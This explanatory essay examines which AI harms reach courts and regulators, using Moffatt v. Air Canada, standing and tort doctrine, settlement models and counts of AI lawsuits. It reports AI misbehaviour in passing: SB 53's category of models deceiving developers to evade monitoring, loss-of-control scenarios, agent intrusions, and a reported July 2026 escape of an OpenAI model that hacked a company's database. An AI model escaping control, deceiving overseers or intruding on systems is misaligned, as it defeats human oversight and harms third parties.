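# Which AI harms reach courts and regulators first, and how that skews the rules

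## How an AI harm becomes a rule

Courts and governments make rules about artificial intelligence (AI) partly in response to harm that has already happened. Someone loses money, a job or a relative, blames an AI system, and takes the matter to a court, a regulator or a journalist. Judges decide who must pay, agencies decide whom to investigate, and legislators draw on the best-known examples when they draft new laws. Most of what outsiders can later learn about these events comes from a record made up of court cases, regulators' enforcement actions, and incident databases, which are public catalogues of events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm.

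The record is not a fair sample of the harm AI does. Injuries that are easy to see and attribute to a company are more likely to enter it than those that go unnoticed, have no obvious victim, or end in a private payment. This distortion is called a selection effect. It matters most for harms that are still rare, so autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are a good test case. It is an open question whether the record and the rules understate the risks from these systems.

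### From a wrong answer to a precedent of sorts

A small Canadian dispute went through every stage from harm to rule. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. That was wrong, and another page of the site gave the correct policy. The harm occurred when Moffatt bought full-price tickets.

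Someone then had to notice the harm. Moffatt did because Air Canada's staff refused him the refund. A customer who read the same answer but never applied for a refund would not have noticed. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) calls this first step "naming", when a person comes to see an experience as an injury. Its example is shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years and took their trouble breathing for granted until they came to see it as a disease, asbestosis. The paper suggests that naming may affect how much disputing a society has more than any later decision does.

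The next step is "blaming", in which the injured person holds someone else at fault. For a harm to count as an AI harm, the person must also blame an AI system. Moffatt had a screenshot, and in February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Yet the airline never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. *A Word of Caution*, by the Canadian law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Conversely, people can fail to blame software that did play a part. A job applicant, for example, may never learn that software rejected them.

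Moffatt complained to the airline by email for months. Felstiner and colleagues call this "claiming", and a claim becomes a dispute when the other side rejects all or part of it. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. If Moffatt had taken it and dropped the matter, there would have been no ruling. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer quoted in National Magazine, wondered whether the airline would have done better to settle, and added that it may have tried.

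Moffatt also had to win the case, and took it without a lawyer to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and has a mandate to work quickly, cheaply and informally. Even there, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that relying on it was reasonable, and that the reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. On 14 February 2024, the tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

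Because the decision was published, other people could treat it as a rule, which is the last stage. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decisions do not bind anyone in later cases, and in an unrelated dispute the tribunal described its own earlier decisions as only persuasive. Business Law Today acknowledged that Moffatt's case was not a court decision but still concluded from it that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. National Magazine was more sceptical and thought small claims court was an unlikely place for the rules on AI and corporate liability to be written. Still, lawyers looking for something to cite about chatbots could cite the 812-dollar order but not the disputes that ended in a coupon.

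Felstiner and colleagues, drawing on surveys from the 1970s, concluded that only a small fraction of injurious experiences ever become disputes and that most drop out at the early stages. They wrote decades before chatbots, so their work gives no rate for AI harms, but AI harms drop out in the same way. Small claims courts and fee waivers help only people who have already named an injury and blamed someone for it, so a cheap tribunal like the one that helped Moffatt does nothing for a customer who never noticed the harm. Even a well-designed survey can't record many of these unperceived injuries, as Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981) pointed out in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*.

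### Courts, regulators and legislatures

In a lawsuit, one or more plaintiffs allege that a defendant's unlawful conduct harmed them. It begins with a complaint, a written statement of the alleged wrongs and the remedy the plaintiff wants. In US federal courts, the plaintiff also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own. Many lawsuits end in a settlement, which the U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* describes as a resolution without a trial, often with a payment and usually without an admission of fault. A settled lawsuit still appears on the docket, the court's log of the case, but the court may never decide who was right. If a judge does decide, the decision can become a precedent, whose principles later judges generally apply to disputes with similar facts and legal issues.

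In an enforcement action, a public agency makes the accusation. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup over its hiring software. Chelle and Ahmad (2026), in *AI Regulation Report*, list the case among those that ended in a monetary settlement and mandatory reforms. The agency's priorities and budget determine which cases of this kind it brings.

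An incident report documents a case in which an AI system's failure or misuse did harm or could have, and it does not need a plaintiff or a prosecutor. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* distinguishes an "AI incident", which leads to actual harm such as injury, damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of rights, from an "AI hazard", which could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, counts as a hazard. Courts rarely see near misses because nobody has a loss to claim for, so incident databases are one of the few places where they can be recorded.

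A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It can deal with events that have never happened. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is an example, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The law applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it requires them to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

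- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
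- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. A regulator can therefore receive details of an incident that the public cannot read.

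Precedents and statutes correspond to two ways of making law. In *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006), the law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski describes courts as working from the bottom up, building general principles out of single disputes, and legislatures as working from the top down, declaring general principles first and leaving their application to future disputes. Schauer opens *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* with the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's classic description of the bottom-up approach, that the common law "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". Agencies can make law both ways, by deciding cases and by writing regulations.

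The selection effect is stronger for case law than for legislation. Courts can decide only the disputes that come to them, so whatever keeps a harm out of court also keeps it out of case law, while a legislature can take up any subject. But selection affects legislatures too, because, as Rachlinski observes, legislative hearings are full of individual stories, and the people who tell them have often come through the same stages as Moffatt. Legislation has also been slow to arrive. Chelle and Ahmad count 1,080 AI-related bills introduced in US states in 2025, most of which did not become law, and they find that courts are handling AI disputes with traditional common-law reasoning in the meantime. Rachlinski does not think either method is better in general, and his comparison gives no reason to assume that statutes will fill the gaps in case law.

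### Agents and loss of control

A chatbot like the one Moffatt used gives an answer that a person then acts on, whereas an autonomous agent pursues a task over many steps and acts on other systems itself, with little human supervision. It might book the flight, file the refund form and write to the airline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent in much the same terms. It adds that people have fewer chances to step in before an agent's mistake does damage, and that when several agents interact, it may be hard to work out afterwards when and how the failure occurred, which makes it harder to assign blame.

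"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases in which people passively hand over control and cases in which an AI system actively undermines it.

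*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of loss of control over AI. To define them, Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and compared 12 concrete scenarios by how severe the harm was and how hard it was to interrupt. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction.

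Whether loss of control can reach a court depends partly on how it is defined. No court will ever hear a case about loss of control in the strict sense. A study of dockets and incident reports needs a definition that covers events that can happen and leave a record, so a broad one is suitable. Under this definition, loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they fail to stop it in time. Apollo Research would class much of this as mere deviation.

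### The arithmetic of a skewed record

Call the share of harms of one kind that end up in a given record its pass-through rate. A harm's share of the record then depends on how often it happens and on how often it gets through:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{N_i \, p_i}{\sum_j N_j \, p_j}$$

*N* is the true number of harms of a given kind, *p* is that kind's pass-through rate, and the sum in the denominator runs over all kinds of harm.

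An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that in one year chatbots cause 1,000 harms and agents also cause 1,000.

| Invented figures | True count | Pass-through rate | Expected entries | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot harms | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 98% |
| Agent harms | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 2% |

The two problems are equally common, but they appear in the record at a ratio of 50 to 1. If each of the 1,000 agent harms independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being recorded, there is a 37 percent probability (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that the record contains none of them.

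A fiftyfold gap in pass-through rates can result from a roughly twofold gap at each of the five stages between the event and the published entry: someone notices, someone blames AI, someone complains, the complaint survives, and somebody decides or publishes it. If 55 percent of chatbot harms pass each stage, about 5 percent pass all five. If 25 percent of agent harms pass each stage, about 0.1 percent pass all five. These figures are also invented, and real rates will vary from stage to stage, but they multiply in the same way. The overall rate also differs between records, since a news story can put an event into an incident database without any complaint.

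The formula is harder to use in reverse, to infer how common harms are from how many are recorded. If the record contains 50 chatbot harms for every harm of the other kind, the two could be equally common but the other kind much harder to record, or chatbot harms could be 50 times as common and both kinds recorded at the same rate. The counts alone can't distinguish these cases, so any correction needs outside evidence on pass-through rates, which the methods for estimating missing harms try to provide.

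Even a perfect count of harms would leave out how much people use each system or are exposed to it, which is needed to calculate the rate of harm. A thousand harms would be one in a million if they came from a billion chatbot conversations, but one in a thousand if they came from a million agent tasks.

### Three meanings of "under-represented"

In the plainest sense, a harm is under-represented if it makes up a smaller share of the record than of actual events, as the agent harms do in the invented table. A disaster that has never happened cannot be under-represented in this sense, because no event is missing from the record.

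Skew can also mean a mismatch between attention and expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent accident costing 10 billion dollars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. Its expected cost is 10 million dollars a year, the same as that of 10,000 chatbot errors a year at 1,000 dollars each. At a 5 percent pass-through rate, the chatbot errors would produce 500 entries a year, while the accident would most likely produce none for a very long time. Regulators who divided their effort by the number of entries would neglect the risk of the accident, even though the record of past harms was accurate. However, this measure requires an estimate of the probability, and the experts whom Bengio and colleagues survey disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

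Rules can also fit a risk poorly even when it has had plenty of attention. The tribunal in Moffatt's case reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that a company is responsible for everything on its website. That reasoning works well for a chatbot but gives little guidance about an agent that does damage on someone else's computers. SB 53 explicitly includes loss of control, but only when it causes death or bodily injury. That category would not cover an agent that escaped its controls and wiped a hospital's billing records if nobody was hurt.

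The answer can depend on which meaning is used. If agents have done little damage, the record may be accurate even though regulators give too little attention to what agents could do. Legislators may also have written a good deal about agents before the first lawsuit, but a court deciding who pays for the billing records may find that none of it applies.

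## Which AI harms can become lawsuits

A victim in the United States who has noticed a harm and blamed somebody for it still needs a claim worth a lawyer's time, a public court that will hear it, a legal duty that covers it, and evidence of what caused the loss. Each requirement keeps some kinds of harm out of court more often than other kinds.

### Noticing the harm

Felstiner and colleagues suggest an indirect way to count injuries that victims never notice. In their hypothetical example, 30 percent of the people living downwind of a nuclear test site should develop cancer, given the dose of radiation, but only 10 percent know they are ill. The gap implies that about two in three patients are unaware of their illness, though nobody can tell which people they are. Asking people directly works less well because questions about symptoms change what they notice.

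The same method would work for hiring software. An audit that ran matched applications through a screening program could estimate how many people it turns away because of their race or age. Subtracting the number of complaints from that estimate would show roughly how many people never found out or never complained.

Some AI harms are much easier to notice than others. A family knows at once that a relative has died, and may find long chatbot conversations on the relative's phone. If someone has published a list of the books used to train a model, an author can search it for their own. A rejected job applicant gets the same email whether a person or a program made the decision. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the company may never detect the intrusion, or may mistake the agent for a human hacker.

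### Finding a lawyer

Few people can pay by the hour to sue a technology company, so injury lawyers usually work for a share of what the client wins, often a third. If a case needs $100,000 worth of the lawyer's time and expert evidence and has an even chance of success, the claim must be worth $600,000 for the lawyer to break even, since a third of that is $200,000 and the chance of earning it is one half. A lawyer could therefore break even on a claim over a death, but not on one over a wrong answer about a bereavement fare.

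*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) divides litigants into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", who are involved in many similar cases. Someone injured in a car crash is a one-shotter, and the insurance company is a repeat player. One-shotters' claims tend to be either so large for them that they can't risk losing, or too small to be worth enforcing. Repeat players have experience with similar cases, know the specialists and can spread their costs over many cases.

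An AI developer that faces a stream of similar claims is a repeat player, while most of its users are one-shotters, though they can hire experienced lawyers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan lists seven complaints filed against OpenAI on a single day in November 2025, which looks more like an organised campaign than seven families acting alone. Expert witnesses may be harder to find than lawyers because, as Ramakrishnan points out, most of the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies. Many outside specialists used to work for those companies, and may still own shares in them or depend on them for access to models.

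A statute can make a small claim worth bringing by fixing the damages in advance. Under US copyright law, the owner of a work registered in time can claim between $750 and $30,000 for its infringement without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Employment discrimination law is less generous. The main federal statute caps compensatory and punitive damages at $50,000 to $300,000 per person, depending on the employer's size, although back pay is extra and a winning plaintiff can usually recover legal fees.

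People with small claims can also combine them in a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. At the minimum of $750 each, claims over 100,000 copied books add up to $75 million. A judge will allow a class action only if the claims have enough in common, and AI can make this requirement easier or harder to meet. When one program replaces hundreds of loan officers, everyone it turned down can point to the same design. But if an airline's chatbot misstates the refund policy, it may tell each customer something slightly different, and the court may have to examine thousands of conversations instead of one page on the airline's website.

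Class actions could even cover harms that no single victim can prove. For example, statistics might show that a moderation program removed too many posts by Black users without showing which posts should have stayed up. But judges have often been reluctant to decide a whole class's claims on statistics, so these suits may not succeed.

### Arbitration, immunity and standing

Many users have already given up their right to sue in a public court. The terms of consumer software often require arbitration, a private procedure in which a paid arbitrator decides the dispute, and forbid users to join a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law overrides a state rule against such terms. Arbitration is usually confidential and sets no precedent. Galanter lists writing the form contract first among the repeat player's advantages.

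People and companies outside the contract are in a better position to sue than customers. An author whose book a developer copied, or a company whose network an AI agent entered, has usually not agreed to any terms. Arbitration clauses also do not bind public agencies. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to sue on behalf of an employee who had signed an arbitration agreement.

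Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 blocks another group of claims by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A person defamed by an AI-generated video generally can't get damages from the social network where a user posted it, though the user has no such protection. Chatbot developers have a weaker argument for immunity because their systems compose the answers themselves, as Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023. The immunity does not extend to federal copyright claims, and it has little bearing on claims about an AI agent that breaks into a computer.

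In federal court, the plaintiff also needs standing, and two Supreme Court decisions make standing difficult to establish for anyone who has only been put at risk. The plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who believed that the US government would intercept their calls with contacts abroad. Some had paid to travel to avoid using the phone, but they could not show that the government had intercepted their calls. The Court held that a future injury must be "certainly impending" and that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that doesn't meet that test.

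In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 had standing to claim damages. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in the bureau's files, which the Court did not count as a concrete harm even though Congress had given consumers a right to sue.

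Both decisions make it hard to sue over a near miss. If an AI agent takes control of a city's water plant and an engineer locks it out in time, the residents could at most seek a court order to prevent a repeat, and only if they knew about the danger and it was imminent and substantial. State courts have their own rules on standing, some looser, but a negligence claim there still requires actual damage.

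### Duty and causation

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that deals with carelessness. According to Ramakrishnan, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. It covers bodily injury and property damage well, but it covers purely financial loss and emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls the resulting gaps "remedial black holes".

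If a careless developer releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer cannot recover the money from the developer under the usual negligence rules. Ramakrishnan compares this to a famous stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and makes intelligent-sounding remarks about the market. Someone who loses money investing on the parrot's advice has no claim against the trader. Most people would see the parrot and the fraudulent agent as very different, but existing doctrine gives courts no way to distinguish them.

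Another of Ramakrishnan's examples is an agent that repeatedly enters another company's database. It destroys nothing, but the company has to spend a lot of money to understand the threat and protect itself. Tort law offers no remedy. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), Intel wanted to stop a former employee from sending mass emails to its staff. The California Supreme Court ruled against the company because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked.

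The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over unauthorised access. They usually need at least $5,000 in losses, which can include the cost of responding to the intrusion. But the access must be intentional, and a developer that lost control of its agent may not have intended any. Ramakrishnan thinks that a court wanting to help the victim would have to borrow from this statute to create a new duty of care. One such intrusion happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's online database.

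A plaintiff with a valid claim must still prove that the defendant's carelessness, and not just its product, caused the loss. If a developer skipped a safety test, the plaintiff has to show that the test would have led the developer to change the model or hold it back. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, argues that the opacity of AI models makes this so hard to prove that developers should pay for harm even when they were careful, a rule known as strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that judges have often relaxed the burden of proof when it would shut out a category of deserving plaintiffs. If a company failed to warn of a danger, for example, courts may presume that the victim would have heeded a warning.

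Good precedents support Ramakrishnan's reply, especially asbestos litigation. But a lawyer deciding whether to take a case can't be sure that a judge will follow them, and that doubt lowers the value of the claim. Causation is especially uncertain when a child who already had a mental illness dies by suicide after using a chatbot. It is also hard to prove which model a hacker used if anyone can download it, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can keep logs. A developer that gives up control of its model by releasing it for download may therefore be harder to sue.

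### Which cases settle

Repeat players can use settlements to influence the law. Galanter argues that a one-shotter cares about the money in the current case, while a repeat player also cares about the rule that will apply to its future cases. It can settle the cases it expects to produce an unfavourable rule and fight the ones likely to produce a favourable one. The US government, for example, appealed only about a tenth of the defeats it could have taken to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. Galanter therefore expected precedents to favour repeat players.

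Galanter called the essay speculative and conceded that only a small share of litigation involves disagreement about what the rule should be. Settlements can also act as informal precedents when lawyers share news of them. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five lawsuits over harm to teenagers, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The settlements fit Galanter's account, but the companies may have been more worried about publicity or the size of a verdict than about the rule a court might set.

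Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, proposed a different reason why tried cases are unusual, one that does not require a repeat player. Their model places every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. In a negligence case, the less care the defendant took, the further right the dispute lies. The plaintiff wins if the dispute lies at or to the right of the standard and loses otherwise. Both sides know where the standard is, but each makes its own error in estimating where the dispute lies, so each arrives at its own probability that the plaintiff will win.

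The plaintiff will accept any settlement that beats the expected result of a trial, after costs, and the defendant will pay anything up to what a trial would be expected to cost it. They go to trial when the least the plaintiff will accept is more than the most the defendant will pay, which happens when

$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J}$$

Here $P_p$ and $P_d$ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the probability that the plaintiff will win, $C$ is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, $S$ is their combined cost of settling, and $J$ is the amount at stake. If $100,000 is at stake, a trial costs $40,000 and a settlement costs $10,000, the case goes to trial only if the estimates differ by more than 30 percentage points.

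Such a large difference is likely only in a close case. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) gives an example. Suppose the plaintiff believes the dispute lies exactly at the standard, which means a 50 percent chance of winning. If the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation to the left, the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16 percent, and the gap of 34 points is enough for a trial. Now suppose the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations to the left of the standard and the defendant's is three. They disagree just as much about the facts, but both are almost certain the plaintiff will lose. Their probabilities differ by about 2 points, so they settle. The same is true of disputes the plaintiff is almost certain to win.

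Tried cases therefore cluster around the legal standard. As the parties' errors shrink towards zero, only the closest cases go to trial, and plaintiffs win half of them regardless of the full set of disputes.

The model assumes that both sides have equal stakes, care only about expected money, make errors of the same typical size, and settle whenever a deal would leave both better off. It also assumes that they know the legal standard, but in the first AI cases nobody yet knows exactly what reasonable care in releasing a chatbot requires. That uncertainty gives the parties more to disagree about, so a wider range of cases should reach trial than in a settled area of law. The stakes are also unlikely to be equal. A developer facing many similar claims has more to lose than a single plaintiff has to gain, and the model predicts that plaintiffs will then win fewer than half of the trials.

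Later research supports the idea that tried cases are not a random sample. Klerman and Lee consider a study of medical malpractice claims perhaps the best test, because experts reviewed the files of both settled and tried cases. Only 10 percent of the claims that involved a real medical error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of the others. But the direction of the bias can change. In private prosecutions in thirteenth-century England, juries found 82 percent of defendants guilty in the cases that the parties litigated but only 37 percent in those they had tried to settle. A study of injury cases in New York City found almost no selection.

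The prediction of a 50 percent win rate has done worse. Most studies find a different rate, although one found rates close to half where trials were rare. Priest and Klein inferred from a 1 percent trial rate that 99 percent of cases settled, but judges end many cases without a trial, and the US settlement rate is closer to two-thirds. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997), which used data on more than 200,000 federal civil cases, found that lawsuits by individuals went to trial more often than other lawsuits and succeeded less often.

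In newer models, one side knows more than the other. If defendants know whether they were careless, the careless ones will tend to settle and the careful ones will tend to fight, so the cases that reach trial make defendants in general look more careful than they are. These models may fit AI cases better than the original one, because the developer has the test results and usually the logs. If so, some of the worst conduct by AI companies would end in a settlement with no ruling. Win rates at trial can still reflect changes in the underlying disputes. Plaintiffs in job discrimination cases, for example, won less often during recessions, when people with weaker claims were more likely to sue.

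### Four harms compared

The table shows how these obstacles apply to four typical harms. In the last column, an AI agent enters another company's system without permission but causes no measurable loss.

| | Death after long chatbot use | Copied book | Rejected job application | Agent break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the victim notice and blame AI? | Often, if the family finds the conversations | Yes, if the training data becomes known | Rarely | Only if the company detects and traces it |
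| Is it worth a lawyer's time? | Yes | As part of a class | Mostly as part of a class | No |
| Arbitration or Section 230? | Arbitration possible; Section 230 a weak defence | Usually neither | Arbitration possible | Usually neither |
| Standing in federal court? | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the software cost the applicant a fair chance | Doubtful, unless the company paid for a response |
| Does a legal duty cover it? | Yes, negligence | Yes, copyright, subject to the defence of fair use | Only if it amounts to unlawful discrimination | Not in tort; the computer fraud statute is uncertain |
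| Can the victim prove causation? | Difficult | Copying is enough | Group statistics may help | Possible with logs |
| Is a settlement likely? | Yes | Yes, if a judge allows a class | Yes | The claim rarely gets that far |

The break-in has the worst prospects, mainly because there is no loss to compensate. If the same agent had disabled a hospital's equipment and a patient had died, the family's claim would look much like the one in the first column. These obstacles therefore work against certain agent harms, such as intrusions, near misses and small losses spread over many strangers, more than against agent harms in general. The copied book does well because Congress set statutory damages for infringement. A legislature could do the same for unauthorised access by agents, and the pass-through rate would rise even if the number of break-ins stayed the same.

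### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Many people would sue after a large disaster, but the company responsible might be unable to pay them. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. Basic precautions cost $10 million and leave a 1 percent risk of the disaster. Advanced precautions cost $50 million and leave a 0.5 percent risk, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and leave a 0.1 percent risk.

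Going from basic to advanced precautions would cost the company $40 million and prevent $1 billion in expected damage. But the company can't lose more than the $5 billion it owns, so under strict liability the change would save it only 0.5 percent of that, or $25 million. A company interested only in profit would therefore stop at the basic precautions.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives the company a better incentive, because a court may decide that a careful developer owes nothing. But with basic precautions, the company's expected loss is $50 million, so complete protection from liability is worth no more than that. This would justify spending another $40 million on advanced precautions but not the $190 million needed for comprehensive ones, which would prevent $1.8 billion in expected damage. Ramakrishnan accepts that no liability rule gives adequate incentives when the harm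 is this large. After such a disaster, the company would have little left to lose and might take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. If it went bankrupt, most lawsuits against it would stop while the creditors divided what remained, and courts might issue few rulings on what it should have done.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law can help a good deal with smaller disasters. It applies without a new statute, and it covers models used only inside a company, stolen models and models that anyone can download. Products liability, which holds sellers responsible for defective goods, would miss many of these because it depends on commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan also thinks judges could fill gaps in the law by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. When a model malfunctions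 badly enough, courts could let juries infer that the developer was negligent.

Better legal doctrine would not remove developers' incentive to avoid finding out about risks. A company that tests for a danger creates evidence that it knew about the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. Some harms may therefore stay hidden, because outsiders depend heavily on developers for information about frontier AI. Legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause, but Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough. He wants independent experts or officials to have the legal power to check on developers before anything goes wrong. In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not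 yet appeared. Ramakrishnan later wrote that these capabilities were emerging by 2026.

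## Counting what AI court cases are about

Given these obstacles, court records should contain many copyright cases, some cases about deaths and very few about break-ins by AI agents. Researchers, law firms and bloggers have counted AI cases, and their totals range from fourteen to more than two thousand, mostly because they chose to count different things.

### Five hundred cases from 39 jurisdictions

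Counting AI court cases requires deciding which courts to search, what to treat as one case, how large a part AI must play in it, and how to sort the cases by subject. *Beyond Regulation* (Assunção, 2025) presents AI on Trial, a census of 500 cases from 39 countries and jurisdictions. It covers court judgments and rulings by administrative bodies such as data protection authorities. It includes only cases that involved direct or materially significant use of AI, which excludes those that mention AI only in passing. Assunção manually classified each case by jurisdiction, court or authority, AI-related issue and year.

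| Largest groups in AI on Trial | Cases | Share of 500 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal profession | 92 | 18.4% | 3 in 2021, 32 in 2024, 28 more by early 2025 |
| Intellectual property | 56 | 11.2% | Fewer than 5 a year before 2022, 27 in 2024 |
| Administrative use of AI | 49 | 9.8% | First cases in 2014, peak of 13 in 2023 |

Together these groups contain 197 cases, or 39.4 percent, and the other 303 fall into smaller groups. The administrative group covers automation in public services such as immigration and benefits. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), for example, an applicant challenged a visa refusal because immigration staff had used a processing tool called Chinook. The court upheld the refusal because a human officer had made the final decision.

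The legal profession group includes the case of a Brazilian lawyer whose petition cited 43 precedents that a generative model had made up. It also includes cases in which nobody complained of harm from AI, such as a 2025 animal cruelty case in Washington, DC, in which judges on both sides of the decision cited ChatGPT while discussing what counts as common knowledge.

### Why made-up citations top the list

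A fabricated citation skips almost all the stages that stop other harms from reaching a court. The error is in the court's own files. A judge or the opposing lawyer looks up the precedent, finds that it doesn't exist, and knows who submitted it. The judge can issue an order without waiting for a plaintiff, a lawyer willing to take the case or proof of financial loss. By contrast, if a patient relies on a medical study that a chatbot invented, nobody has the job of checking whether the study exists.

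This group is therefore large at least partly because courts are well placed to spot fabricated citations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide list of decisions about them. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported 712 decisions on the list in December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that blogs about legal AI.

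Detection alone probably does not explain a threefold rise in under ten months. More people may be writing court papers with chatbots, more judges may be checking them, or both, and a count of decisions cannot show how much each contributes. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case in *AI Hallucination Cases* only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material, and acknowledges that the full set of fake citations must be larger.

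### From fourteen suits to several hundred

Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, studied a much smaller set, the fourteen private lawsuits over generative AI pending in American courts on 1 October 2023. Solow-Niederman started with a litigation database at George Washington University, removed a British case and a challenge to a government agency, searched for suits against any of seven companies or containing the words "generative AI", and left out two suits that had already ended. Most of the fourteen centred on copyright, and Solow-Niederman names eight such suits, brought by authors, artists and the photo agency Getty Images. The others included privacy claims and a defamation claim against OpenAI.

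Copyright litigation has grown a lot since then. A tracking website's *Master List of Lawsuits v. AI* (2024) shows 80 US suits on 7 February 2026 and 90 on 10 March. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) shows 139 by 31 August.

One of the most recent counts of all AI litigation, *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026), by the consulting firm J.S. Held, reports 426 cases by the end of June 2026, including 73 filed that year. At that rate, there would be 146 filings in 2026, about 74 percent more than the 84 the firm counted for 2025. The firm nevertheless says filings are on pace to more than double.

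Copyright and related claims by creators still make up most of the cases J.S. Held records, but other kinds have joined them. In the second quarter of 2026, the firm recorded class actions over the use of people's voices to train models, a suit by Florida's attorney general alleging that safety failures in ChatGPT contributed to violent incidents, and a suit by the AI developer xAI to overturn Colorado's AI law. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* finds that deaths remain the main basis for product liability suits against generative AI companies, with claims over deepfakes and intimate images now following. Jones Walker, a law firm, sees copyright suits shifting from the works that developers put into their models to the text and images the models produce.

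Published opinions show a different mix. Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, searched a US government repository for federal opinions with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in their first ten pages. They found 727, dating from 2006 to April 2026, and discarded 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted most of the remaining 559 by topic. To test the sorting, two people labelled 50 of the opinions. Agreement was 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

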